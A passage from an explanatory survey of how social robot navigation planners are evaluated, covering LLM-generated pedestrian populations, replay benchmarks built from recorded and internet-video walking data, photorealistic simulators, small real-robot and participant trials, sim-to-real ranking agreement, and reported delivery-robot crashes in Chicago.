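| Comparison | Robot travel time | Mean pedestrian delay | Worst-decile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched base and matched deadline | 8.6 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Same pair, second language model | 9.1 | 25.6 | 26.5 |
| All 28 pairs of populations | 8.7 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| All 28 pairs, only cells that every planner completed | 5.0 | 21.5 | 22.1 |

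With 104 cells and three pairs of planners, the matched experiment has at most 312 comparisons per measure, so the 22.4% is at most about 70 reversals. Time pressure reduced the delay caused by the reactive planner and ORCA but increased the delay caused by early yielding, which shifted the planners' relative positions.

Failed runs could have distorted the rankings by travel time, because a robot that crashes or gets stuck is recorded as taking the full 45 seconds. The last row therefore includes only cells in which all three planners finished every variant with both populations. In those cells, rankings by delay still reversed about four times as often as rankings by travel time.

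Part of this difference probably comes from how close the planners' results are. Averaged over all runs, the robot's travel time was 22.9 seconds for the reactive planner, 24.2 for ORCA and 28.4 for early yielding. Mean delays were 1.25, 0.65 and 1.06 seconds, respectively. The closest two planners differ by 1.3 seconds in travel time but by only 0.19 seconds in delay, so a small change in behaviour can more easily reverse a ranking by delay.

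Some reversals may also be too small for a pedestrian to notice. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so if one of the three pedestrians in a head-on cell arrives one step later, the mean rises by 0.033 seconds, which is more than the tie limit. Tan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A count of reversals with a tie limit of, say, half a second would be more useful to someone choosing a robot.

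The rates also don't show whether the overall winner changed, because the published averages combine all eight populations. In those averages, ORCA caused the least delay but hit walls or other fixed objects in 7.1% of runs. The reactive planner reached its goal most often, in 90.3% of runs.

### Narrow spaces

The researchers also measured how much each planner's delay varied with the pedestrian population. For each planner and cell, they subtracted the lowest mean delay across the eight populations from the highest. This range averaged 2.23 seconds in spaces 1.8 m wide and 0.50 seconds in spaces 4.2 m wide. Pedestrians' habits matter more in a narrow passage because somebody has to give way, whereas people with more room can walk around the robot.

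Robots also fail more often in narrow spaces. In the cells that all planners completed, the range no longer shrank steadily with width, so robot failures account for some of the effect.

### How much depends on the simulated people's design

The formulas that turn answers into motion involve many choices that no observations of real people settle. Tan and colleagues therefore tried three other sets of formulas on twelve episodes. Two gave reversal rates for mean delay of 24.2% and 24.6%, close to the original's 24.5%. The simplest set, which links separate answers to separate parameters, gave 37.5%.

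That simplest set also matched the original on only 76.8% of the rankings by mean delay. Replacing one plausible formula with another changed about 23% of the rankings, about as many as changing the time pressure did in the main experiment. The two figures come from different sets of episodes, but they suggest that the design of a simulated population can affect rankings as much as the kind of people it is meant to represent.

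In another check, the researchers randomly reassigned the complete motion profiles among the personas and rebuilt five populations. A persona labelled cautious could now walk like a hurried one, so populations chosen by such labels should differ mainly by chance. The reversal rate for mean delay fell from 28.4% to 19.8%, which is still high. If the five populations included the homogeneous crowd, it would have stayed different from the others and caused some of the remaining reversals. The rest would be reversals that any two random samples of the same people produce, and anyone comparing unmatched crowds would need to subtract those reversals.

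The matched pair avoids this sampling problem, but it has another source of randomness. After the change to a deadline, the language model gave at least one different categorical answer for 201 of the 202 personas. Language models can answer the same question differently the second time, so asking again about the unchanged records would show how many of these differences were random.

The pedestrian model matters even more for how often rankings reverse. On twelve episodes without obstacles, Tan and colleagues replaced ORCA with the Human-like model, in which pedestrians respond to visual signs of a coming collision. Among cells that all planners completed with both models, rankings by mean delay reversed in 10.5% of comparisons with ORCA pedestrians and 35.2% with Human-like ones. Rankings by travel time reversed in 3.2% and 2.4%, respectively.

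In every version, delay rankings were less stable than travel-time rankings, and this comparison is the reliable part of the result. The rate ranged from a tenth to over a third, and can't be applied to a real pavement. Tan and colleagues describe their populations as controlled inputs to a simulator, not estimates of any city or group, and they have no data linking real people's answers to how those people walk. Li and colleagues also warn that plausible responses don't show that a simulated person behaves like a real one. In their tests, personas showed or correctly suppressed an assigned trait in 91.5% of trials, but those trials involved surveys, chatbots, websites and apps.

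### Rankings of learned planners

The reversals in PopNavShift show that planner rankings depend on the pedestrian population. They don't show that learned planners overfit, because none of the three planners learned from a crowd. Two learned planners could likewise swap ranks in a new crowd without either having overfitted, because the new pedestrians suit one planner's strategy better.

Yao and colleagues did not make a similar comparison, but their published success rates for four crowds allow one. The clearest change in ranking is again between planners that are not trained. Model-predictive control's success rate was 5.9 percentage points higher than ORCA's in the training crowd and 19.7 points higher in the crowd with groups, but 10.6 points lower in the crowd with some faster walkers. Each planner was tested on 1,250 episodes per crowd, so chance variation in the test episodes can't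 explain all of this change.

Among the learned planners, SafeCrowdNav led CrowdNav++ by 3.0 points in the training crowd and trailed it by 3.5, 1.2 and 6.1 points in the other three crowds. Each gap is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs for at least one of the two planners, so three new runs of each might give the opposite order.

Yao and colleagues' table has six learned planners, which form 15 pairs, and each pair's ranking can reverse in any of three new crowds. Of these 45 comparisons, 6 reversed by success rate, 2 by the robot's time to goal, and none by the share of time the robot spent where somebody was about to walk. These figures are rough because four of the six planners are versions of the same design and the count treats even tiny gaps as rankings. Both versions of Yao's full method had the highest success rates in all four crowds.

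The people in these tests ignored the robot, so every planner's pedestrian delay was zero. Planners can be ranked by delay only when pedestrians react to the robot. The stable rankings here therefore don't contradict the unstable delay rankings in PopNavShift.

*Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis, 2024) compares eight planners over 500 scenarios per condition, with pedestrians who could respond to the robot. One planner, RGL, was trained by reinforcement learning among ORCA pedestrians. The other seven include ORCA, the social force model and several planners that predict people's paths and optimise the robot's own. The crowds ranged from 15 pedestrians who all followed the same model to mixtures in which four walked straight ahead regardless and three stood still. RGL succeeded more often than the path-predicting planners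 in nearly all the experiments, including those that changed density, width and walking direction, so its advantage over them in success rate was fairly robust. The study did not measure pedestrian delay.

Stratton and colleagues also observed that social-force pedestrians gave way much more readily than ORCA pedestrians. Van Der Meer and colleagues had found the social-force crowd harder for untrained robots. Pedestrians could see the robot in both studies, so visibility alone can't explain the disagreement about which crowd is easier.

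### Competitive and cooperative pedestrians

Simulated people can also be learned. Chung, Oh and colleagues, in *MAC-ID*, trained pedestrians by reinforcement learning and gave each a number that sets how much it cares about its neighbours. The reward for pedestrian $k$ is

$$r_k = r_k^I + \phi_k\, r_k^N$$

where $r_k^I$ rewards the pedestrian's own progress and penalizes its collisions, and $r_k^N$ is the average of the same reward for everyone within 5 m. A pedestrian with $\phi = 0$ is selfish. Positive values make it cooperative, and negative values make it gain when others do badly. During training, $\phi$ varied at random between −2 and 2.

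The number changes the pedestrians' behavior as intended. With 50 pedestrians on a 50 m by 50 m map, the most adversarial ones spent an average of 57.9 time steps per episode in collision, and the most cooperative ones spent 8.9. Even among the most cooperative, only 63.8% reached their goals with fewer than ten collisions, which is far from how people walk. The researchers acknowledge unnatural movements such as jittering.

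These pedestrians populate BSON, a benchmark released with the model, in which users set the number of people, the obstacles and the range of $\phi$. Its score for one episode is

$$RC \times 0.95^{c} \times (50\,PE + 50\,SP)$$

where $RC$ is the share of the route completed, $c$ counts collisions, and $PE$ and $SP$ rate the directness of the path and the robot's speed from 0 to 1. Pedestrian delay plays no part in it.

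Chung and colleagues compared four learned planners among 24 pedestrians with values of $\phi$ from the whole range. Three used different reinforcement-learning algorithms and scored 65.1, 56.6 and 50.1. The fourth imitated the lowest-scoring of these three and scored 48.9. Chung and colleagues argue that varied pedestrians prevent a planner from inflating its score by specialising in one pedestrian model. But all four planners were trained and tested on the same mixture of MAC-ID pedestrians, so they could still have specialised in that mixture.

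The single mixture also hides whether a planner wins among cooperative people and loses among adversarial ones, because it gives each planner one average score. BSON can already separate these cases by varying $\phi$. The same four trained planners could run once with only positive values and once with only negative ones. Adding runs without the robot would provide a baseline for measuring each pedestrian's delay.

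## Tests on recorded pedestrian movement

A replay test moves simulated pedestrians along paths that real people walked, whereas the pedestrians in the earlier experiments followed rules, formulas or networks that researchers had designed. Someone films a street or a square, software extracts each person's position over time, and a simulator replays those positions while the planner steers a simulated robot among the pedestrians. The pedestrians keep to their recorded paths whatever the robot does.

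### How SocNavBench works

Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021) built the replay test *SocNavBench* from ETH and UCY, two public collections of pedestrian paths recorded with no robot present. They picked 33 episodes of up to a minute each, with 44 people on average and at least 24 in each. They left out nearly empty scenes and tried to give the robot sensible routes, such as from a building's exit to the end of a pavement. Earlier tests often removed one recorded person and gave the robot that person's task, but SocNavBench adds the robot as an extra walker, so the recorded pedestrians had not made room for it.

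The simulator replays the pedestrians' paths at their original speed. If the robot hits somebody, the program records a collision and the person keeps walking. An episode counts as a success if the robot reaches its goal in time without hitting a person or an obstacle.

Pedestrian delay is always zero in replay, so Biswas and colleagues measure disturbance indirectly, using the robot's distance to the nearest person and the time to collision. The time to collision is how long the robot and a person would take to touch if both kept their current speed and direction. If a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.4 m/s approach each other head-on from 3 m apart, the time to collision is $3/2.4 = 1.25$ seconds. A robot that follows close behind someone at the same speed has a long time to collision despite the small distance.

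The tests compared the social force model, ORCA, SA-CADRL (a version of CADRL with added social rules) and a planner that avoids walls but ignores people. The times in the table cover the 29 episodes that all four planners completed.

| Planner | Successes out of 33 | Episodes with a pedestrian collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 32 | 0 | 15.9 s |
| ORCA | 24 | 8 | 22.1 s |
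| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 15.1 s |
| Ignores people | 9 | 23 | 16.1 s |

SA-CADRL is the only learned planner here, and Biswas and colleagues think it met situations it had not seen in training. That is likely, but there are two other possible causes of its results. The version they used takes in only the three nearest people, and it was trained among agents that ran the same policy and did their share of the avoiding. They adjusted ORCA so that the robot would do all the avoiding itself, but they did not adjust SA-CADRL this way, so the comparison is uneven.

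The test is also small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 56% to 85% for ORCA and 38% to 70% for SA-CADRL. SocNavBench can generate more episodes by sampling new starts and goals for the robot, but these episodes reuse the same recorded people.

### A head-on encounter

A person in a recording can't react to a robot added later. For example, a test might add a robot heading towards a person who was recorded walking alone down the middle of a corridor. Both are modelled as discs with a radius of 0.3 m, so their centres must be at least 0.6 m apart sideways when they pass. The robot moves 0.4 m to its right. A real person would probably move aside too, and moving 0.3 m would leave a gap of 0.1 m. The recorded person stays in the middle, so the discs overlap and the test counts a collision.

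If the corridor is 1.5 m wide, the person leaves 0.45 m free on each side, and a robot 0.6 m wide can't get past. Every planner fails that episode unless it backs the robot out of the corridor.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give supermarket aisles and hospital corridors as examples. They defend replay for wide, busy places, where people walk in streams and a robot should not make anyone deviate, and for robots that should always give way, such as one carrying hospital laundry. These are good reasons to penalize a robot for pushing in, but they don't justify replay in the narrow corridor, where even the most deferential robot needs the other person to move a little.

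Replay can also make a robot look safer than it is. If the robot cuts in 5 cm ahead of somebody, the recorded person keeps walking and no collision occurs. A real person might stop short and get bumped from behind, or sidestep into the robot's new path. Replay also cannot produce a reciprocal dance, in which a robot and a pedestrian keep moving to the same side as they try to pass each other, because recorded pedestrians do not react to the robot.

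The invisible-robot tests suggest that replay puts planners such as ORCA at a disadvantage because they rely on people to cooperate. In the simulated crowds of *Learning When to Adapt* (2026), BRNE, which also relies on cooperation, did worse when nobody reacted to the robot, while GenSafeNav's success rate fell only from 100% to 97.2%. A ranking based on replay will therefore tend to favour planners that do all the avoiding themselves.

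### Letting the recorded people react

*HiCrowd* (2026) tests planners on the same recorded scenes in two ways. In one, pedestrians replay their recorded paths without reacting to the robot. In the other, ORCA steers them around the robot, from the same starting points to the same goals. One reason the paper gives for keeping replay is that people may overlook a small robot and fail to react in time.

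When ORCA controls the person in the corridor, the person moves over and the robot gets past, but only because ORCA assumes that they share responsibility for avoiding a collision. ORCA also replaces everything the person did between start and goal, including any pause or detour. Biswas and colleagues left out reactive pedestrians because any model of them brings assumptions about speed, acceleration and how close people are willing to come.

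The resulting bias can be large. In *Crowd against the machine*, Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) ran three planners in a simulated corridor with 0.1 people per square metre. One drove straight ahead and ignored everyone, yet it got the same top score for avoiding collisions as the other two because the crowd kept out of its way.

### Walking videos from 29 cities

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, use replay for both training and testing, on a much larger scale. They cut 44 walking-tour videos, filmed on foot in 29 cities, into 20-second clips. Existing vision software estimated distances, marked the walkable ground and tracked the people. The simulator runs on only a flat map and a list of moving people, and the planner receives the same information. The robot starts where the camera was two seconds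 into the clip and has to reach a point on the camera's route at least 15 m away.

Training used 6,075 episodes from 25 videos of 12 cities. The test used 2,155 episodes from 19 videos of 17 other cities, so the places were new as well as the crowds. A random split of the clips would have been a much weaker test, because neighbouring clips from one walk could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

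The test episodes still have much in common with the training episodes. They come from the same kind of video, were processed with the same software, and passed the same filter, which removed 27% of all clips, including those where the reconstruction failed. Wang and colleagues also used the test episodes to compare design choices, such as learning from scratch versus starting from an imitation of the camera's route, where they kept the version that did better. The difference was only 1.4 percentage points, so any bias from this choice is probably small.

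The released policy succeeded in 92.6% of test episodes. It hit a person in 3.7%, hit an obstacle in 1.9% and ran out of time in 1.8%. The published 95% interval, 91.4% to 93.7%, treats the episodes as independent, although each video supplies 113 of them on average. Of the 159 failures, 27 came from a video of a shopping street in Zurich and 19 from a video of an evening walk in Paris, compared with an average of about eight per video. Resampling whole videos would give a fairer, wider interval.

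The crowds are also mostly thin. An average test frame contains 2.3 people, and about a third of the frames contain nobody.

### Replay compared with reactive models

Wang and colleagues tested policies on the same episodes with two kinds of reactive pedestrians. In one, the social force model moves the people, using each person's recorded path as their desired route. Unlike *HiCrowd*'s ORCA pedestrians, they follow the recording until something disturbs them. In the other, Trajectron++, a network trained on the paths in the training videos, predicts each person's next movements from the recent movements of the people and the robot.

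They also trained one policy with each kind of pedestrian, using shorter training runs than for the released policy. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the percentage of episodes that ended in a pedestrian collision in brackets.

| Pedestrians in training | Test: replay | Test: social force | Test: Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 91.4 (4.4) | 93.4 (1.8) | 91.9 (4.1) |
| Social force | 75.6 (21.1) | 88.7 (7.6) | 75.5 (21.8) |
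| Trajectron++ | 90.0 (5.7) | 93.3 (2.3) | 91.3 (5.2) |

The policy trained on replay had 59% fewer pedestrian collisions when tested with social-force pedestrians instead of replayed ones. With Trajectron++ pedestrians, it had only 7% fewer, a difference that could be chance. Pedestrians can respond to the robot in both models, so the size of the reduction depends largely on which model is used. Neither figure shows how many of the replay collisions real people would have prevented.

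The policy trained with social-force pedestrians collided almost three times as often when people stopped making room, much like the planner that Yao and colleagues trained among considerate people. But it also did worse than the replay-trained policy among social-force pedestrians, even though it had trained with them, so its training must have gone less well for some other reason. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so an unlucky run is one possibility.

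Longer-trained versions of the three policies ranked in the same order in Arena, a separate simulator with photorealistic streets, where the social force model moves the people. Over 160 scenarios, the replay-trained policy succeeded in 81.2%, the Trajectron++-trained policy in 70.0% and the social-force-trained policy in 58.1%. HEIGHT, the strongest rival planner, succeeded in 75.0%. The 95% intervals for HEIGHT and the replay-trained policy overlap, so the replay-trained policy's lead over HEIGHT is less certain than its lead over the social-force-trained policy.

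The replay-trained policy hit a person in 13.8% of the Arena runs, even though pedestrians in Arena react to the robot. Arena has up to 14 pedestrians per scenario, longer routes and a slower robot, and the policy has to build its map from simulated camera images. Its high score in replay, even on new cities, did not fully carry over to these conditions.

### The path that the walker took

To check their simulator, Wang and colleagues moved the robot along the route taken by the person who had carried the camera. The simulator counted this route as collision-free in only 72% of episodes. It recorded a collision with a pedestrian in 21% and with an obstacle in 7%.

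The person had actually walked there, and presumably didn't bump into somebody as often as one clip in five. The recorded pedestrians had also made room for them. Most of the 28% are therefore probably false alarms. Wang and colleagues don't say what caused them, but the simulated robot takes up 0.7 by 0.5 m, more floor than most walkers need, and people in a busy street pass within centimetres of each other. A 20 cm error in somebody's estimated position can then be enough for a collision. Mistakes in the map could explain the obstacle collisions.

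If tracking errors can block a route that was open, some episodes may have no collision-free route, and a perfect score may be impossible. A policy can still score higher than the walker's 72%. The walker's route failed in about 600 episodes and the released policy failed in 159, so the policy succeeded in more than 400 episodes in which the walker's route counted as a collision.

Colliding less often than the recorded walker doesn't make the policy better than a person at walking through crowds. The policy receives the same estimated positions and map that the simulator uses to detect collisions, so it can steer around a pedestrian whose position was estimated wrongly, while the walker could see only people's real positions. On a street, the robot loses this advantage because it has to avoid real people using its own imperfect estimates.

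In replay, everyone's movements are known in advance, so a search program could find the highest achievable score by looking in each episode for any route that reaches the goal in time without a collision. If it found one in 96% of the episodes, a score of 92.6% would be 3.4 points below the best possible. Reporting the policy's score separately for episodes in which the walker's route passes the check would also help. At least one route is known to be open in those episodes, so a failure is much more likely to be caused by the planner.

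### What the recordings leave out

Recordings made without a robot contain no reactions to one. People may slow down to look at a robot, give it more room than they would give a person, or fail to notice it. Only trials with people can show how often each of these happens.

Rare events are missing because the recordings are short. The test videos contain 12 hours of usable footage. If something happens on average once in 100 hours, say a child running out of a doorway, the chance that it appears at all is

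$$1 - e^{-12/100} \approx 0.11$$

A robot working ten hours a day in such places would meet it about every ten days. The filter may make this worse by removing clips in which people moved so unusually that the software lost track of them.

Who films, and why, determines which places are recorded. Walking tours show streets that viewers like to look at, such as Istiklal Street in Istanbul or a snowy street in Tromsø, so they provide little evidence about hospital corridors. SocNavBench uses large outdoor spaces, and Biswas and colleagues defend replay mainly for such spaces.

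A moving camera also misses much of what is around it. In the test by Wang and colleagues, measurements cover only 21% of the map around the robot. The simulator treats the rest as free ground, so a wall there can't cause a collision. The released policy covered 15.2% of its distance on ground that the camera had mostly never seen, compared with 11.2% for the walker. When Wang and colleagues trained a variant to avoid unseen ground, this share fell from 14.4% to 12.7%, but the success rate fell from 91.4% to 87.4%.

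People outside the camera's view are missing from the recording too. The tracker starts to follow a person only after four consecutive frames with a visible torso, and drops them after eight frames (0.8 seconds) without a detection. Somebody overtaking the camera from behind is missing until they enter its view. Somebody coming the other way disappears from the recording soon after passing the camera, so a robot that stays a few metres behind the camera's position may never meet them. Fixed-camera recordings avoid this problem as long as the whole area stays in view.

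The simulator moves only pedestrians and treats everything else as part of the scene, so trams and bicycles can leave errors in the map. The Zurich street where the policy failed most often had both trams and bicycles.

### Photorealistic scenes with scripted people

Newer benchmarks are designed to make simulation more realistic by improving the robot's camera images. They often use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a real scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to photographs, so that a program can draw the scene from new viewpoints. This helps planners that work from images, but it does not make the simulated people walk more like real people.

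*SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 such scenes and 500 human figures. A language model suggests trips people might make, such as from a reception desk to a workstation, and a conventional crowd planner computes their paths. Another program animates their arms and legs. The paths are thus synthetic, like the populations in PopNavShift, but these people don't react to the robot. They walk at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, well below the average in Helbing and Molnár's model.

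The best success rate among the four planners Huang and colleagues tested was 21.5% in easy episodes and 3% in hard ones. Even with all pedestrians removed, success rates were only 23% to 41%, so people caused only part of the difficulty. The pedestrian-collision rates are hard to interpret. In the hard episodes, the planner NoMaD hit nobody, but 96% of its runs ended because it kept hitting obstacles, perhaps often before it met anyone.

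Five human operators drove the same robot by keyboard, using only its camera picture and the direction of the goal. They succeeded in 95.5% of easy, 85.5% of medium and 80.0% of hard episodes, and hit a person in 18.5% of the hard ones. Their results are a more useful human reference than the walker's route, because the operators faced the same pedestrians as the planners, with the same robot body and top speed. The results also suggest that a robot limited to 0.5 m/s can't easily avoid people who walk faster and never yield.

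*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocNav Bench, which is unrelated to SocNavBench. SocNav Bench reconstructs nine real places, including parks, streets, offices and a campus. The simulated people choose random goals and take the shortest path to them at about 1 m/s, without cooperating with the robot. Their movement is not based on recordings of people in those places.

The benchmark measures social compliance as the share of the robot's distance travelled on ground where people may walk, such as pavements and crossings, with failed runs counting as zero. SocialNav, the planner released with the benchmark, scored 82.5%, and the next-best planner scored 36.1%. Most of this difference comes from their success rates of 86.1% and 47.8%. Dividing compliance by success gives the average for successful runs, about 96% for SocialNav and 76% for the other planner. The measure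 penalizes a robot for crossing a lawn but not for cutting in front of a person.

A run in SocNav Bench can also count as a success with two collisions, as long as the robot gets within 3 m of its goal. SONG allows no contact with people and requires the robot to get within 1 m. Huang and colleagues also tested SocialNav, which succeeded in 19% of their easy episodes and none of their hard ones. Both benchmarks look realistic, so the gap must come from other differences, such as the scenes, the routes and the rules for success.

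The realism of people's movement has to be measured separately. *PEDRA* (2025) proposes some measurements for pedestrians in computer-generated video. One counts how often people come within 10 cm of each other, and the paper also discusses how real walkers tend to slow down as a crowd gets denser. The same checks would work on the paths in SONG or SocNav Bench, with recordings of similar places for comparison. However, a simulated crowd could pass them all and still respond unrealistically to a robot.

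## Trials with real robots among people

To see how real people react to a robot, roboticists have to run one among them. They do this in short demonstrations reported at the end of simulation papers, in trials with recruited participants, and in observations of robots working in public places.

Tests of real robots among people are usually small. Grzeskowiak and colleagues attribute this to the cost and the risk to participants, and say that the groups in such tests barely amount to a crowd. They built their crowd simulator partly for this reason. Their simulated corridor holds between 50 and 350 people in each of 100 scenarios, and few laboratories could hire 350 people for even one scenario.

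### Demonstrations in simulation papers

*NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes two drives by a four-wheeled robot whose planner had trained entirely in simulation. On one drive, the robot went from outdoors into a teaching building and along a busy corridor. On the other, it looped through a crowded lobby. The paper describes selected encounters, including one where two people approached while an obstacle blocked the robot's right side. The drives are evidence that the planner can work with real sensors and real people, but a failure rate can't be calculated from a few described encounters.

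Wang and colleagues trained a planner on replayed walking videos, then put it on a four-legged robot without further training and sent the robot to goals 8 to 10 m away. People walked through five scripted encounters in one indoor and one outdoor scene, and the team ran each encounter twice with each planner. They counted a run as a failure if the robot hit an obstacle or came within 0.3 m of a person.

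| Planner | Indoors | Outdoors | Total | 95% interval | Success in Arena (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, replayed pedestrians | 9/10 | 10/10 | 19/20 | 76% to 99% | 81.2% |
| Learned, Trajectron++ pedestrians | 7/10 | 8/10 | 15/20 | 53% to 89% | 70.0% |
| MPPI, not learned | 5/10 | 3/10 | 8/20 | 22% to 61% | Not tested |

MPPI samples many short movements and steers by the ones that score best. Here it treated each detected person as an occupied patch of floor and did not use their velocity, so it often reacted late. The two learned planners received velocities, so their lead over MPPI may come more from that extra information than from learning.

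The difference between 19 and 15 successes could easily be due to chance. The planner trained with Trajectron++ may also have had less training, since Wang and colleagues seem to have taken it from their shorter training runs.

All three planners used the same collision monitor, a separate safety program, so each score reflects the combined performance of the planner and the monitor. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the monitor intervened.

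The best planner's one failure happened indoors, when the robot couldn't get out of an approaching person's way in time. The robot's hardware limited it to 0.5 m/s, while the planner had averaged 1.28 m/s in the replay simulator.

### Twenty runs without a collision

The 19 successful runs covered about 177 m and lasted under eight minutes in total. Even a perfect score would have proved little. By the same calculation as for simulated episodes, 20 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of

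$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

or about one failure in seven runs. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs. At three minutes per run, including the walk back to the start, that is about 15 hours of testing for one planner in one kind of crowd.

Running ten encounters twice each also gives less information than running twenty different ones, especially if the same people follow the same script both times.

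### Do simulated scores predict physical ones?

Small physical tests would matter less if simulated scores reliably predicted physical ones. Checking this requires running the same planners in simulation and on real robots. Few crowd-navigation studies do so, and none covered here reports a correlation between the two sets of scores across several planners.

Wang and colleagues come closest to checking whether a ranking in simulation holds on a real robot. The two learned planners they ran on the robot ranked in the same order there as in Arena, but that would happen by chance half the time. They did not run the planner trained with social-force pedestrians, which did worst in Arena, on the robot. Including it would have made the check stronger, because three planners ranked at random match a given order only one time in six.

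In *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot ran Uni-NaVid, a navigation model that follows written instructions using camera video, in one real place and in a simulated reconstruction of it. Sun and colleagues describe its behaviour in the two as qualitatively consistent but give no success rates for the comparison. With only one model and one place, the comparison can't show whether the simulator ranks models correctly, or whether the agreement would hold in different lighting, a narrower corridor or a busier hour. Their benchmark also has only one or two people per episode, walking set routes at about 1 m/s, so even close agreement would be little evidence of how the model behaves in crowds.

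An older comparison, in the 2021 paper *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*, used more planners but no people. Xu, Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three policies to drive through fields of fixed obstacles. One turned laser scans directly into speed and steering commands. The other two adjusted the settings of the dynamic window approach, one using laser scans and the other a map built up from them. The direct policy had the lowest success rate of the three in simulated layouts that none had trained on.

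They then ran all three, along with the dynamic window approach at its default settings, three times on each of three physical courses. The direct policy succeeded three times on the easy course, once on the medium one and never on the hard one. The others succeeded every time. The direct policy was therefore the weakest on the physical courses, as it had been in simulation.

The other two learned policies took similar times in simulation after training on the largest set of layouts, but on the medium physical course the policy using the map averaged 14.7 seconds and the one using laser scans averaged 24.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the map smooths out the noise of a real sensor. Their explanation is plausible, but three trials per course are too few to confirm it.

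Research on robot arms is further ahead. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) discusses the usual measures of agreement. Pearson correlation checks whether the two sets of scores lie near a straight line, but it is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, counts a swapped pair more heavily if the real difference between the two is large:

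$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ is its simulated success rate, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of real runs, and in 85%, 88% and 60% of simulated runs. The simulator swaps the top two, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the measure is $(10 + 10 + 0)/3 \approx 6.7$ points.

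*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 between simulated and real scores for eight robot-arm policies. Agreement improved with more trials across a wider range of tasks and surroundings. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, with a rank violation of zero. But in five of the six combinations of policy and task, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one. Such a simulator is good for choosing between policies but gives poor estimates of how often the chosen one will fail.

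These results probably don't carry over to crowds, because a robot arm's simulator has to predict how a block slides or falls, not whether a person will decide to step aside.

### Recruited participants

Controlled trials let researchers repeat one encounter with many people. Most of the recent examples here use hand-written planners.

In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 32 people each met a robot five times under each of two planners based on the social force model, for a total of 160 trials per planner. The researchers randomized the order. They also included runs in which a hidden operator drove the robot, but told participants that it was always autonomous. The operator drove so much more slowly than the planners that these runs don't provide a controlled comparison between a planner and a human driver.

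If none of the 160 trials with one planner had ended in contact, the upper bound would be about 1.9% per trial. This would be too optimistic, because the trials involved only 32 different people. Suppose that one person in twenty behaves in a way that the robot can't handle. The chance that a random sample of 32 includes no such person is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

The sample wasn't random either. The researchers recruited through university social media groups, and the participants were 23 to 41 years old, so the trial included no children or elderly people. Twenty of the 32 already knew mobile robots, and the group trusted robots more than neutral populations do.

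*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studies legible motion, which makes a robot's intentions easy to read. Participants walked up and down a hallway to put stickers on two easels while a robot came towards them. Each participant did five trials, one with each version of a model-predictive-control planner. The effects of legible motion depended on how the planner represented the robot's intention and on whether the person was distracted. The effect of distraction supports testing with distracted people as well as attentive ones.

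The robot moved at 0.33 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.34 m/s, the average in Helbing and Molnár's model, contributes about four-fifths of the speed at which they approach each other, and so mostly controls how they pass. A good result in such a trial may partly reflect people's skill at walking round slow objects.

Each participant also met the robot about 30 or more times in one session, and people may behave differently once a robot is familiar. They might stop staring at it and give it less room, or cut in front of it because they have learned that it stops. Either change could alter a planner's collision rate even if the planner stayed the same. Researchers could check for this by comparing early encounters with late ones and by inviting people back after some weeks.

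Participants also know that researchers are watching them. The hallway researchers withheld their specific aims and gave people a task, which should help, but everyone still knew that the study was about robot navigation. People who have just agreed to take part in such a study are unlikely to walk into the robot while reading a message.

*Point of View* (2026) studies how sociable people find a robot when it follows a path from a reinforcement-learning planner, sometimes with an added nod of its head, and when it follows one from the dynamic window approach. Because the paths were fixed beforehand, every participant judged the same movement. The people could react to the robot but it couldn't react to them, which is the reverse of a replay test. Their ratings therefore can't show how safely the planner would respond to a person who does something unexpected.

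### Robots on public pavements

Observers in public places can watch people who never volunteered for a study. In autumn 2021, for *Robots Among Us*, graduate students in San José watched delivery robots among pedestrians, questioned passers-by and interviewed local people. The robots' operator, Kiwibot, gave the students logistical support. Such observation can reveal behaviour that no designer thought to simulate, but nobody can repeat the same street scene with a second planner.

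Commercial deployments cover far more ground, but the public knows little about what happens in them. Chicago had about 100 delivery robots from Coco and Serve, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. In March 2026, one robot from each company broke the glass of a bus shelter. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) lists no injuries from either crash. Government Technology reported that a Coco manager called his company's crash "rare" and "isolated". Outsiders can't check that without knowing how many trips the robots made.

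Chicago's permits require the companies to report injuries, according to CBS News Chicago, and two city offices review monthly reports from both companies, according to WBEZ. A resident's petition asks the city to pause the programme until it has released safety data. The petition's organiser told ABC7 Chicago that he was getting reports of collisions with people, pets and cyclists. The reports he received can't give a collision rate, because people chose whether to send them and the number of uneventful encounters is unknown. Lawsuits can't give one either, for the same reasons. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) covers a woman who alleges that a robot struck her repeatedly and a New Jersey cyclist who says he plans to sue over another collision, but it doesn't establish what happened in either case.

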